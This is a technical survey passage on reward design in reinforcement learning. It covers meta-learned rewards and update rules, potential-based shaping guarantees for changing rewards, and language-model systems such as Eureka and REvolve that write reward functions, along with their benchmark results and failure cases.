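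Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, give the outer loop more freedom by training the agent on a weighted sum of the task reward, the designer's auxiliary reward and a learned term. They argue that potential-based shaping, the standard safe choice, does little to help policy gradient methods. The shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards always add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so they leave the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make individual estimates of it noisier.

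Many different rewards can lead to the same final policy, including the original sparse one, so the outer loop also needs a preference for rewards that are easy to learn from. Gupta and colleagues point out that frequent rewards are not enough. A reward of −1 in every state except the goal is frequent but gives the agent no direction. Their outer loop instead learns the agent's discount factor $\gamma_\varphi$ along with the reward, and maximizes

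$$J(\theta(\phi,\varphi)) - \lambda_\gamma\,\gamma_\varphi$$

Here $\theta(\phi,\varphi)$ is the policy that training produces, and $\lambda_\gamma$ sets the penalty for a high discount factor. An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to future rewards, so it can do well on the task only if the reward distinguishes the best action almost immediately. In the paper's tests, the method produced good policies even with badly chosen auxiliary rewards.

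### Learned subgoals

The outer loop can also learn the rewards for an agent's parts. In *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021), a manager chooses between single actions and a set of options and earns the task reward. Each option has its own reward network and a second network that determines when the option stops. The two networks together define a subgoal, and meta-gradients adjust both to make the option more useful to the manager.

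This method requires the same options to serve many tasks and, unlike option-critic, does not train them directly on the task reward. In grid worlds and the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab, it found varied options that lasted several steps and that agents used often. A new manager with random initial weights also learned unfamiliar tasks faster with these options. The designer had to supply a set of related training tasks but no longer had to choose the subgoals.

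### The cost of differentiating through learning

Computing a meta-gradient over many updates requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results of each one, so memory use or computing time grows with the length of the agent's life. It also requires second derivatives, because each policy update already contains a derivative. This is why Zheng and colleagues limited the calculation to five updates, which cover only 20 steps in Random ABC.

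Cutting the calculation short biases the meta-gradient. In the example with two actions, suppose the agent makes two inner updates before the outer loop scores it. Both updates depend on $\eta$, so the full meta-gradient is $0.25 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125$. If the algorithm traces only the last update, it gets 0.0625. The direction is still right here, and a larger outer step would compensate. The error is more serious if a reward hurts at first and helps later, because an outer loop that measures only the early effect will change the reward in the wrong direction.

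The network that predicts the rest of the lifetime return reduces this short-sightedness, because it can predict the extra reward that a visit to A will bring in later episodes. Some bias remains, since the gradient still leaves out the reward's effects on policy updates more than five steps back. One variant that Hu and colleagues tested instead carries a running estimate of $\partial\theta/\partial\phi$ from one update to the next, so the effects of older updates remain in the calculation. For a policy with a million parameters and a reward with a thousand, that estimate would contain a billion numbers.

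An evolutionary outer loop needs no derivatives. Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena. Winning is a sparse reward that comes at the end of a match, so the inner loop trained each agent on its own internal reward for events such as capturing a flag. As the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the outer loop replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including their internal rewards and learning settings. The final agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. The outer loop could use the results of matches of any length, but it required training many agents at once.

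*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats the reward function as a reinforcement learning agent. Its action at each step is the reward it gives the policy, and it receives a higher reward when the policy does well on the task. The outer loop can then use ordinary PPO and treat the policy's learning as part of an unpredictable environment. This avoids second derivatives, works with any inner learning algorithm, and keeps the memory needed for the outer update independent of that algorithm. However, the outer loop does not use available information about how rewards change a policy, so its estimates are probably noisier.

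They tested the method on a simulated robot arm from the Meta-World collection. Each policy started at random and had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Policies succeeded more often with the learned reward than with the tasks' hand-made dense reward, and made almost no progress with only a sparse reward for success. At test time, the reward network received only the sparse signal, but the outer loop had used the dense rewards to train it, so the method still required someone to design dense rewards for the training tasks.

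The learned reward worked equally well when the goal or door was in a new position. After training on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window or sweeping a puck off a table, it still improved random policies on five new kinds, but their success rates were far lower. This fits the results from the grid worlds, where the reward also transferred to new agents within a familiar family of tasks.

Another way to avoid tracing every update is to assume that the inner loop converges. Gupta and colleagues do this, then use the condition for convergence to calculate how the final policy depends on the reward. But this approach normally needs second derivatives that are hard to estimate from an agent's experience, as Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Many methods that need less computation avoid these derivatives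 but retrain the policy almost fully before each change to the reward.

Zeng and colleagues' algorithm needs only first derivatives and updates the reward and the policy together. It penalises the policy for falling short of the best policy for the current reward, instead of requiring it to be the best. It also adds a bonus for random behaviour, which makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. Without this bonus, the best policy in the two-action example jumps from never taking the first action to always taking it as $\eta$ passes 0, so it has no useful derivative. With a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, the best policy takes the first action with probability $\sigma(\eta/\tau)$.

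The bonus also distorts the result. If $\tau = 1$ and the learned reward cannot exceed 1, the agent takes the better action at most 73% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$ it can do so more than 99.99% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore shrink $\tau$ during training, and prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the original problem, which may be only a local optimum. The guarantee is weak in practice, because the number of samples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. Halving the error could take 1,024 times as many samples, compared with eight times if $\tau$ stays fixed. In tests on a grid world and on a small language model that learned to write happy tweets, the algorithm reached better solutions than comparable methods.

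Training a reward and a policy together can also make both unstable. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) train a reward network without a meta-gradient, teaching it to rank whole episodes in the same order as the sparse task reward. When several agents had to find paths through a shared grid, they sometimes fell into repetitive behaviour, which the learned reward then reinforced. More exploration reduced this problem.

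### Learning the update rule instead

The outer loop can keep the reward fixed and change how the agent learns from it. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-written update rule with a neural network. They trained the network only on toy problems, where it learned its own alternative to value functions, but agents trained with it achieved non-trivial scores on Atari games.

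*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) greatly scaled up this approach with DiscoRL. A DiscoRL agent outputs action probabilities and a list of predictions that have no fixed meaning. A separate meta-network receives these outputs and the task rewards, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. The outer loop trains the meta-network by meta-gradient, using a large population of agents in different environments. Researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

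Oh and colleagues first trained a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They tested it without further changes on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. They then added both sets to the training environments to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that neither had been trained on. DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, including Atari. The Atari result is weaker evidence of generality because Disco57 was trained on the same games. The rules also worked on games with very different screens and actions, and improved with more, and more varied, training environments.

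The predictions contained information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the policy would soon become. A hand-designed value function would include only the first.

DiscoRL does not change the task reward, so the best policy for the task stays the same. The learned rule could still fail to find that policy, because the meta-network has no convergence guarantee like the one for tabular Q-learning. The rule's reliability in a new setting has to be tested.

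Two papers from 2026 report such tests. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, an early neural network version of Q-learning, on six tasks. Each agent was a small network that received a short list of numbers instead of images and trained for 4 million steps. Gaspard also trained a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives average final scores for five agents; higher is better.

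| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN scored higher than Disco103 on four of the six tasks. Oh and colleagues had developed Disco103 under very different conditions, with larger networks that learned from images for up to 200 million steps. The test shows that a rule that excels under those conditions may be a poor choice for a small agent with little experience. GREMLIN never beat DQN, but it beat the untrained rule on all six tasks, so training on even artificial games can produce something general about learning.

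The methods also differ greatly in how much preparation they need. Gaspard cites 2,048 specialized processor cores running for 60 hours for Disco103, and about 34 billion steps of experience for the best version of Disco57. GREMLIN used 225 million steps, and DQN needs no such preparation.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in a setting absent from its training, where a teammate learns at the same time. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07. When they paired the trained Disco103 agent with its teammate's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training, so the improvement had depended on the teammate. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams, both with its own teammate and with unfamiliar ones.

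In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, partly because they often got in each other's way. Agents trained with the learned rule Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. On this measure, Disco103 produced more flexible behaviour, although its designers had trained it only on single-player games.

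## Guarantees for rewards that change during training, 2012 to 2026

The 1999 theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same only if the potential is fixed throughout training, but most useful auxiliary rewards change. A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent sees more of its world, and a learned reward changes with every outer update. Researchers have since extended the theorem to many changing rewards. The extended guarantees have conditions that are easy to break by accident, and they cover the agent's final policy, not its learning speed.

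### Adding to the task reward or replacing it

Theorems about shaping apply directly only to rewards that add something to the task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates these from three other kinds of changing signal:

| What the signal does | Example | Do the shaping theorems apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the task reward | A novelty bonus | Yes, if the bonus has the right form |
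| Replaces the task reward | A model of human preferences, retrained as the agent improves | Not without a separate proof |
| Redistributes or relabels the task reward | Splitting the score for a finished text among its words | Not without a separate proof |
| Changes something other than the reward | Choosing which tasks the agent practises | No |

When a reward is added to the task reward, one can check whether the additions cancel out, so that the task reward still determines which policy is best. Replacing the task reward removes it from training, so this check no longer applies. Redistribution keeps an episode's total reward the same and changes only when the agent receives it. Relabelling treats whatever the agent achieved as though it had been the goal, and does not generally preserve the total.

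Some rewards seem to change even though the rule that assigns them is fixed. The potential for a reward machine, for example, rises as the agent moves from stage to stage. The 1999 theorem still applies, provided that the machine's state counts as part of the agent's state.

### Updating the potential

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko (2012) allowed the rule itself to change at every step. If $\Phi_k$ is the potential in use at step $k$, their shaping reward is

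$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The shaping reward adds a state's potential when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, using the same version of the potential both times. The terms therefore cancel as they do for a fixed potential, and only the potential of the starting state remains.

The agent can again gain reward by going in a loop if leaving a place subtracts its current potential instead of its potential on arrival. Suppose place A has a potential of 0, and place B has a potential of 0.1 when the agent arrives but 0.05 a moment later, because B is no longer new. With $\gamma = 0.99$, arriving at B adds 0.099. If leaving subtracts the old value of 0.1, the round trip adds exactly 0 after discounting. If leaving subtracts the new value of 0.05, the round trip adds about 0.05, and the agent can repeat it whenever B's potential recovers.

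In Bahrpeyma's restatement of the theorem, the potential must stay within fixed bounds if the task never ends. If the task has episodes, the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action, and designers normally set it to 0. The potential may come from almost any source, including the agent's own value estimates. When it comes from those estimates, however, the guarantee applies to a larger decision problem that includes the agent's internal state, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it also holds for the original task.

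In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any ordinary reward function into a changing potential over states and actions, but Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the method's guarantee covered only the first action of an episode, so later actions could still be wrong. Their own method, PIES, fades the shaping reward to zero during training, so the agent finishes on the task reward alone but loses the help of the shaping reward.

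### Paying back a novelty bonus

A novelty bonus can depend on everything the agent has seen, which makes it hard to write as a potential. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found that most of the work is already done. Let $F_t$ be the bonus at step $t$, and $U_t$ the discounted sum of bonuses from then until the end of the episode. By definition,

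$$F_t = U_t - \gamma\,U_{t+1}$$

This is the potential form with $\Phi_t = -U_t$, and the designer never has to calculate $U_t$. Only the end of the episode needs fixing. On the last step, $N-1$, the method replaces the bonus with a charge for all the earlier ones:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

Dividing by the power of $\gamma$ makes up for discounting, so the bonuses add nothing to the episode's return.

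A bonus can still help even if a later penalty always cancels it, because the agent takes time to learn about the penalty. Early in training, the agent follows the bonuses to new places. It later learns to ignore them, and they stop helping if this happens before it has solved the task.

The proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions. Counts, ICM and RND meet this condition. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for being where its actions strongly influence what happens next, generally does not.

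The large final penalty can also make the agent treat places it reaches late in an episode as bad, even though they may be the important ones in a hard exploration task. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each step's bonus, so the bonuses and the final penalty both average about 0.

Another remedy is to collect the charge sooner. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, take each bonus back after a delay of $D$ steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. For most of the episode, the reward is then

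$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{F_{t-D}}{\gamma^D}$$

Generalized Reward Matching also lets the designer take a bonus back in several parts. They prove that it can reproduce every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies.

They tested these schemes on an 8-by-8 version of DoorKey. The bonus was $\alpha/n$, where $n$ counts the agent's visits during the episode to the same square with or without the key. The table shows the training steps needed and the average episode length afterwards, for $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$.

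| Bonus | Unadjusted | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | – |
| Never taken back | 6.07 million; 62.0 steps | – |
| Taken back at the end | Never learned | 1.26 million; 51.2 steps |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.18 million; 37.6 steps | 1.19 million; 38.0 steps |
| Taken back after 1 step | 5.86 million; 35.7 steps | 1.67 million; 37.5 steps |

With the ordinary bonus, the agent learned to delay reaching the goal. When the agent is about to reach the goal, waiting one step reduces the discounted reward by 0.005. If it has visited its square three times, waiting there earns another $0.025/4 = 0.00625$, so it gains more than it loses. Subtracting the bonus after 10 steps removed this incentive and still left the agent enough time to use the bonus as a hint.

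With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting loses about 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025. The ordinary bonus did little harm at these settings. With it, the agent learned in 1.46 million steps, slightly sooner than the 1.67 million it needed when the bonus was taken back at the end with the average subtracted. Without a bonus, it needed 2.95 million steps but finished with the shortest episodes. Converting a bonus therefore helps most when the bonus is large enough to distort the task.

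### When episodes are long

The final deduction grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, taking back a bonus of 0.1 requires a deduction of 0.27 after 100 steps and about 2,300 after 1,000 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* when they applied the method to an RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent never scored a point, whether or not they subtracted the average.

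Shorter delays did better, but even with a delay of one step, the agent scored significantly lower than one with the ordinary RND bonus. PIES, which removed the bonus by the middle of training, did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. None of these methods beat the unprotected bonus, although all of them preserve the best policy in theory.

Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed ADOPS, which changes a bonus only when it would reverse the agent's judgement about an action. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward ($V_E$ and $Q_E$) and for the bonus ($V_I$). For each action, the algorithm calculates

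$$\Omega = (V_E + V_I) - \big(Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')\big)$$

which is the total value of following the current policy minus the total value of taking this action first. It then adds a correction to the bonus:

$$F_2 = \begin{cases}\min(0,\ \Omega-\epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E\\ \max(0,\ \Omega) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Suppose that a state is worth 0.5 in task reward and 0.2 in bonuses, and that watching a noisy television there would be worth 0.4 and 0.5. The television has the higher total, 0.9 against 0.7, although it is worse for the task. The algorithm cuts its bonus by slightly more than 0.2, which brings the total just below 0.7. If the television offered only 0.25 in bonuses, its total would be 0.65 and the algorithm would leave the bonus alone.

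This method works without episodes and lets the agent keep a net gain from its bonuses, as long as the gain does not favour the wrong action. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. Value estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers also tried a version that phases the correction in gradually. This version scored significantly higher than the ordinary RND bonus over 20 runs. The evidence comes from a single game, where novelty bonuses help far more than in most Atari games.

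### The value of knowing more

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) argue in *BAMDP Shaping* that taking back a bonus at the end of an episode wrongly treats the agent's discoveries as having no further use. An agent that finds a key in one episode can use that knowledge in the next. They build a theory around what the agent has learned. Russell also helped prove the 1999 theorem.

In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, an idea from the 1950s, the state consists of the agent's situation $s$ and its history $h$, which contains everything the agent has observed so far. The agent begins with beliefs about which environments are likely and updates them after each observation. A learning algorithm is then a policy for this larger problem, and the best policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

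Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating earns 21 per step. Moving to or from a nearby bush costs 5. There is a 10% chance that eating at the bush earns 150 per step, and otherwise it earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying on the weed forever is worth $21/0.05 = 420$. If the caterpillar tries the bush and returns when it finds no food, its expected return is

$$-5 + 0.95\Big[\,0.1 \times \frac{150}{0.05} + 0.9\,\big(-5 \times 0.95 + 0.95^2 \times 420\big)\Big] \approx 600$$

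The caterpillar should therefore try the bush. Many learning algorithms would keep it on the weed because they compare fixed plans without accounting for what they might learn along the way. The fixed plan of going to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth only 280 on average. A bonus of more than 140 for exploring the bush would correct the mistake.

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state and history into two parts:

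$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}$$

The value of opportunity is the value of being in state $s$ given only the initial history $h_0$. The value of information is how much the agent's observations change that value. Being at the bush is worth 637 before the first bite. Finding food raises this to 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. Finding none lowers it to 394, so under this definition the information is worth −243, even though the caterpillar learns from it that it should go back to the weed.

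This split helps explain why a bonus works in one environment and fails in another. Novelty bonuses stand in for the value of information, so they fail on a noisy television, which provides no useful information. Rewards for getting closer to a goal and penalties for surprise both stand in for opportunity. A penalty for surprise can keep a driverless car away from erratic drivers, but it could also make the car avoid Times Square because the advertisements there are unpredictable.

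### Potentials over the whole history

A potential can depend on the history as well as the current state. The shaping reward is then

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

where $\phi(h)$ might be the number of different places the agent has visited. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a reward never changes which learning algorithm is best. They also prove the converse, that any reward without this form will make the wrong algorithm best in some set of environments.

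This guarantee suits an outer loop that trains an agent to learn. In the paper's test, the inner agent had ten pulls on two slot machines and did not know which paid out with probability 0.9 and which with probability 0.1. Without shaping, the outer loop produced agents that switched machines too often, and it corrected this slowly. The researchers then used the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first as a potential. With this shaping, agents learned sooner to stay with a machine that had paid out, and they still reached the best strategy.

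When the researchers gave agents the same number directly as a reward, the agents stuck too long with the first machine that paid out. If an agent chooses at random until a machine pays out, that machine will be the bad one one time in ten. The direct reward still made it worthwhile to keep pulling it.

Ordinary training needs a stronger condition, because the agent is looking for a policy that does well in each episode. Over an episode of $N$ steps that begins at training step $t$, the shaping rewards add up to

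$$\gamma^N \phi(h_{t+N}) - \phi(h_t)$$

The first term depends on what the agent does during the episode, so a policy could gain by raising $\phi$ instead of doing the task. Lidayan and colleagues rule this out in the long run by requiring that $\phi$ never falls and has an upper limit. Under these conditions, $\phi$ cannot rise by more than a chosen small amount $\epsilon$ after some point in training. From then on, a policy that maximizes the shaped return is within $\epsilon$ of the best task return. The theorem does not specify when this happens.

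For example, suppose that one of 100 levers gives a reward of 10 and the potential $\phi$ is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that has tried them all receives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 100 - 100 = -10$ on every step, whichever lever it pulls, so the shaping reward no longer affects its choice. In the researchers' experiment, this potential made the agent try more levers and still settle on the right one, while a bonus for varied behaviour kept drawing it to other levers.

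The proof also requires episodes of equal length. Otherwise an agent could avoid some of those negative rewards by ending the episode early. The fix is to add up the shaping rewards for the missing steps and give the agent the total when the episode ends.

Lidayan and colleagues used this remedy in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. They compared three uses of the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs for each:

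| Auxiliary reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance, paid directly | Climbed further early on, then avoided the goal to collect more reward |
| Current distance as an ordinary potential | Kept the best policy but did not speed up learning |
| Greatest distance so far as a history potential | Reached the goal sooner and kept the best policy |

The ordinary potential may have failed because it penalizes the car for rolling back, which the car must do to gain speed. The greatest distance reached so far never falls, so using it adds no extra penalty for rolling back. The researchers smoothed this record so that one lucky climb did not use up the whole reward. The result depended partly on the choice of measurement, since Müller and Kudenko had obtained good results in Mountain Car with an ordinary potential based on speed.

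A curiosity bonus for prediction error rises and falls, so it does not meet the condition as it stands. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials: the error of a fixed model on the current state, and the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. In a small environment with a noisy television, an agent with the original bonus ended up watching the television. An agent with both potentials found the real reward sooner than one with no bonus.

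### Bounds on learning speed

Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong (2003) analysed learning speed through the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives the agent useful information about that action. According to Bahrpeyma's summary, when shaping makes this horizon short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task.

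Suppose an agent must try each of four moves 100 times in every square before it can rule out the bad ones. In a grid of 400 squares, this takes 160,000 steps. If a shaping reward lets the agent search only the 40 squares around the best route, it takes 16,000. This reduction depends on the shaping reward being accurate, because the agent won't find the best route if the reward wrongly excludes part of it.

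Abhishek Gupta and colleagues (2022) built shaping rewards into a method that explores by seeking novelty, and proved that certain shaping rewards reduce the number of samples it needs. The proof assumes both that way of exploring and a suitable shaping reward, so it does not guarantee a reduction for every potential or learning algorithm.

### Where proofs and programs part

According to Bahrpeyma, standard practice can depart from the theory when it uses replay buffers, reward normalization or approximate value functions. A replay buffer stores old steps so the agent can learn from them again. If the program updates the potential for the state the agent entered but keeps the old one for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the fixed-potential form, but the potential will soon change again, so the agent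 learns from a series of slightly different problems.

Reward normalization, which rescales rewards to keep them in a convenient range, can also prevent the cancellation. Suppose the program divides rewards by 1 when the agent goes from A to B, and by 2 when it comes back. With a fixed potential of 0.1 at B, the agent gains 0.099 on the way there and loses 0.05 on the way back. The loop again gives a net positive reward, even though the designer used the correct formula.

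Neural networks add a further difficulty because they only approximate the values, and each change in the reward gives them a new target to learn. The theorems describe the decision problem and do not show that a network will keep up with the changing reward.

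## Language models that write reward functions, 2023 to 2026

A theorem can show that a shaping reward is safe, but someone still has to come up with the reward. Most designers write a formula, train an agent, watch what it does and change the formula. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Serena Booth and colleagues (2023) in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight research teams that explained how they had designed their driving rewards also used trial and error.

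Since 2023, researchers have used language models to automate this work. The usual loop has four steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the environment, and writes one or more reward functions as computer code.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each reward function.
3. An outer score rates the trained agents.
4. The language model receives the most successful code, with a report on the training, and writes revised versions.

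Using a language model to write reward functions is a way of tackling Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem with a better source of candidates. The model can add a term or restructure the whole formula, using what it has learned from text about robots and physics, rather than trying numbers from a fixed list. The outer score determines which rewards are kept, so its flaws also affect the final behaviour. A generated reward usually replaces the task reward, which is one of the cases that Bahrpeyma places outside the shaping theorems.

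### Eureka, step by step

Eureka used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. The model received a description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the simulator code that computes the agent's observations. This code showed which variables a reward could use. The prompt included general advice on writing rewards but no examples for the task.

Eureka had GPT-4 write 16 candidate reward functions at a time, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran without errors. Eureka used each working candidate to train one agent with PPO. The benchmark's program then measured the agent's success, for example its running speed or whether it had opened a door. Eureka kept the best candidate and asked GPT-4 for 16 revisions. Each search lasted five rounds, and each task had five separate searches, for a total of up to 400 reward functions per task.

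GPT-4 also received a record of how each reward component changed during training. The prompt advised it to rewrite the whole reward if success stayed near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop a component whose value hardly changed. Without this record, the average score on the nine standard robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues illustrate these revisions with a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target angle. The revised reward was

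$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30d} + 0.3\,e^{-10x} - 0.2\,p$$

where $d$ measures the remaining rotation, $x$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and $p$ is a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The first version had added $x$ itself as a positive reward, which encouraged the hand to keep away from the object. The revision corrected this but introduced another oddity. The penalty $p$ is 0 up to a speed of 0.5 and $e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$ at any higher speed $\omega$. It is therefore close to 1 just above the limit and only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so it hardly discourages very fast spinning. The loop has no reason to correct such a mistake if the agent still scores well.

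Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks, 20 of which required two robot hands. They report that it outperformed the benchmark's expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the two-handed ones, or 24 of 29. Its agents learned the two-handed tasks in fewer steps on average.

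The benchmark's designers had tuned the PPO settings for the human-written rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. But Eureka chose among hundreds of candidates using the same measure of success that the researchers reported. They retrained agents on each final reward five times, which makes a lucky result less likely.

### When no program can score the behaviour

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses comments from a person instead of the program that Eureka needs to measure success. An expert describes the environment in Python, and GPT-4 writes a reward function and corrects any errors when the code runs. After training, a user watches a video of the agent and types what should change. When the researchers asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it lay the wrong way up, and one comment about its orientation fixed this.

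Text2Reward's first reward functions, written before any human comments, trained agents about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. On one of the harder tasks, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had also received an example reward from a related task. Comments helped less without the example. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, using only the videos and learning curves.

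Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) used human judgement as the outer score in *REvolve*. They argue that a designer who could write a good measure of driving could probably write a good reward too. People watched pairs of clips, each about 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the better driver. The Elo rating system, used in chess, converted these choices into a score for each reward. The evaluators also ticked boxes for what they liked or wanted improved, and GPT-4 received this feedback when revising the reward.

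Hazra and colleagues also changed the search. Eureka keeps only the best candidate, which may cause it to settle too early on one kind of reward. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards. GPT-4 creates new rewards by modifying one component of an existing reward or combining components from two. A new reward joins a population only if it scores at least the population's average. Hazra and colleagues report better results than Eureka in simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand.

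| Method | Outer score | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Measured success at the task | The benchmark's program |
| Text2Reward | None; written comments guide revisions | A person watching videos |
| REvolve | Elo rating from pairwise choices | People watching videos |
| RDA (2026) | Rating of how well each part of the task was done | A vision-language model viewing frames |

### Better searches and what they cost

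Two comparisons from autumn 2026 test what has improved since Eureka. One of them, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), put 14 published methods into a common framework and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions, and most searches trained 40 agents each. An automated version of REvolve, which used the benchmark's score instead of human choices, did best overall, while the other methods performed similarly.

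The researchers also tested 30 design choices, most of which made little or no clear difference. Four helped: showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation, summarizing its feedback, scoring candidates by task success, and evaluating each agent at the point in training where its own reward peaked. After a small search over such choices, they built two methods that beat all six older ones. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. ERA-U never used the benchmark's score and relied on a vision-language model's ratings of video frames.

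Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, gave the language model more control. In their system, ARBO, the model works as an agent with access to a full record of every candidate's code, score, training curves and error messages. It can search this record and keep notes before it writes the next batch. Older methods show the model only a selected part of the record. In one run of a tree-search method, 79% of the candidates never appeared in a later prompt.

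ARBO's average success rate on ten two-handed tasks, with 128 candidates per search, was 91.8%, compared with 79.2% for Eureka and 65.5% for automated REvolve. Agents trained only on the sparse reward for success averaged 1.4%. The averages for the three search methods use the best score from each search, and each candidate reward function was used to train only one agent, so luck probably inflates them somewhat. ARBO's advantage was largest in controlling a power grid, where feedback was sparsest, and disappeared in traffic control, where the agent received feedback on every step. The advantage also depended on a capable language model, since a model without step-by-step reasoning produced almost no improvement.

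The two studies rank Eureka and REvolve differently. They used different tasks, language models and search sizes, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

Training the agents takes most of the compute in a reward search. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, a typical search used 40 million steps to find a reward on which an agent then trains for one million steps. Based on the paper's totals, a search took about 24 hours on one H200 GPU for the humanoid robot tasks, and about 5 hours on eight processor cores for the simpler robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues estimate that a full search on complex control tasks takes hundreds of hours. A search may still be worthwhile when the agent would learn almost nothing from the task reward alone.

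Researchers have tried to avoid some of this training. CARD, an older method, checks whether a new reward function scores recorded successes above recorded failures before training with it. It used about a tenth as many training steps as the other methods in the comparison and did worse, though by less than the difference in training might suggest. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that rewrites the robot's control code after each attempt. This takes much less computation, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

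### High scores for the wrong behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View* also examines whether agents with high scores behaved as intended. Two of its authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. In nine of the 67 clips of humanoid walking and crawling tasks, the robot earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed. Simple scripted robots earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was at least partly at fault.

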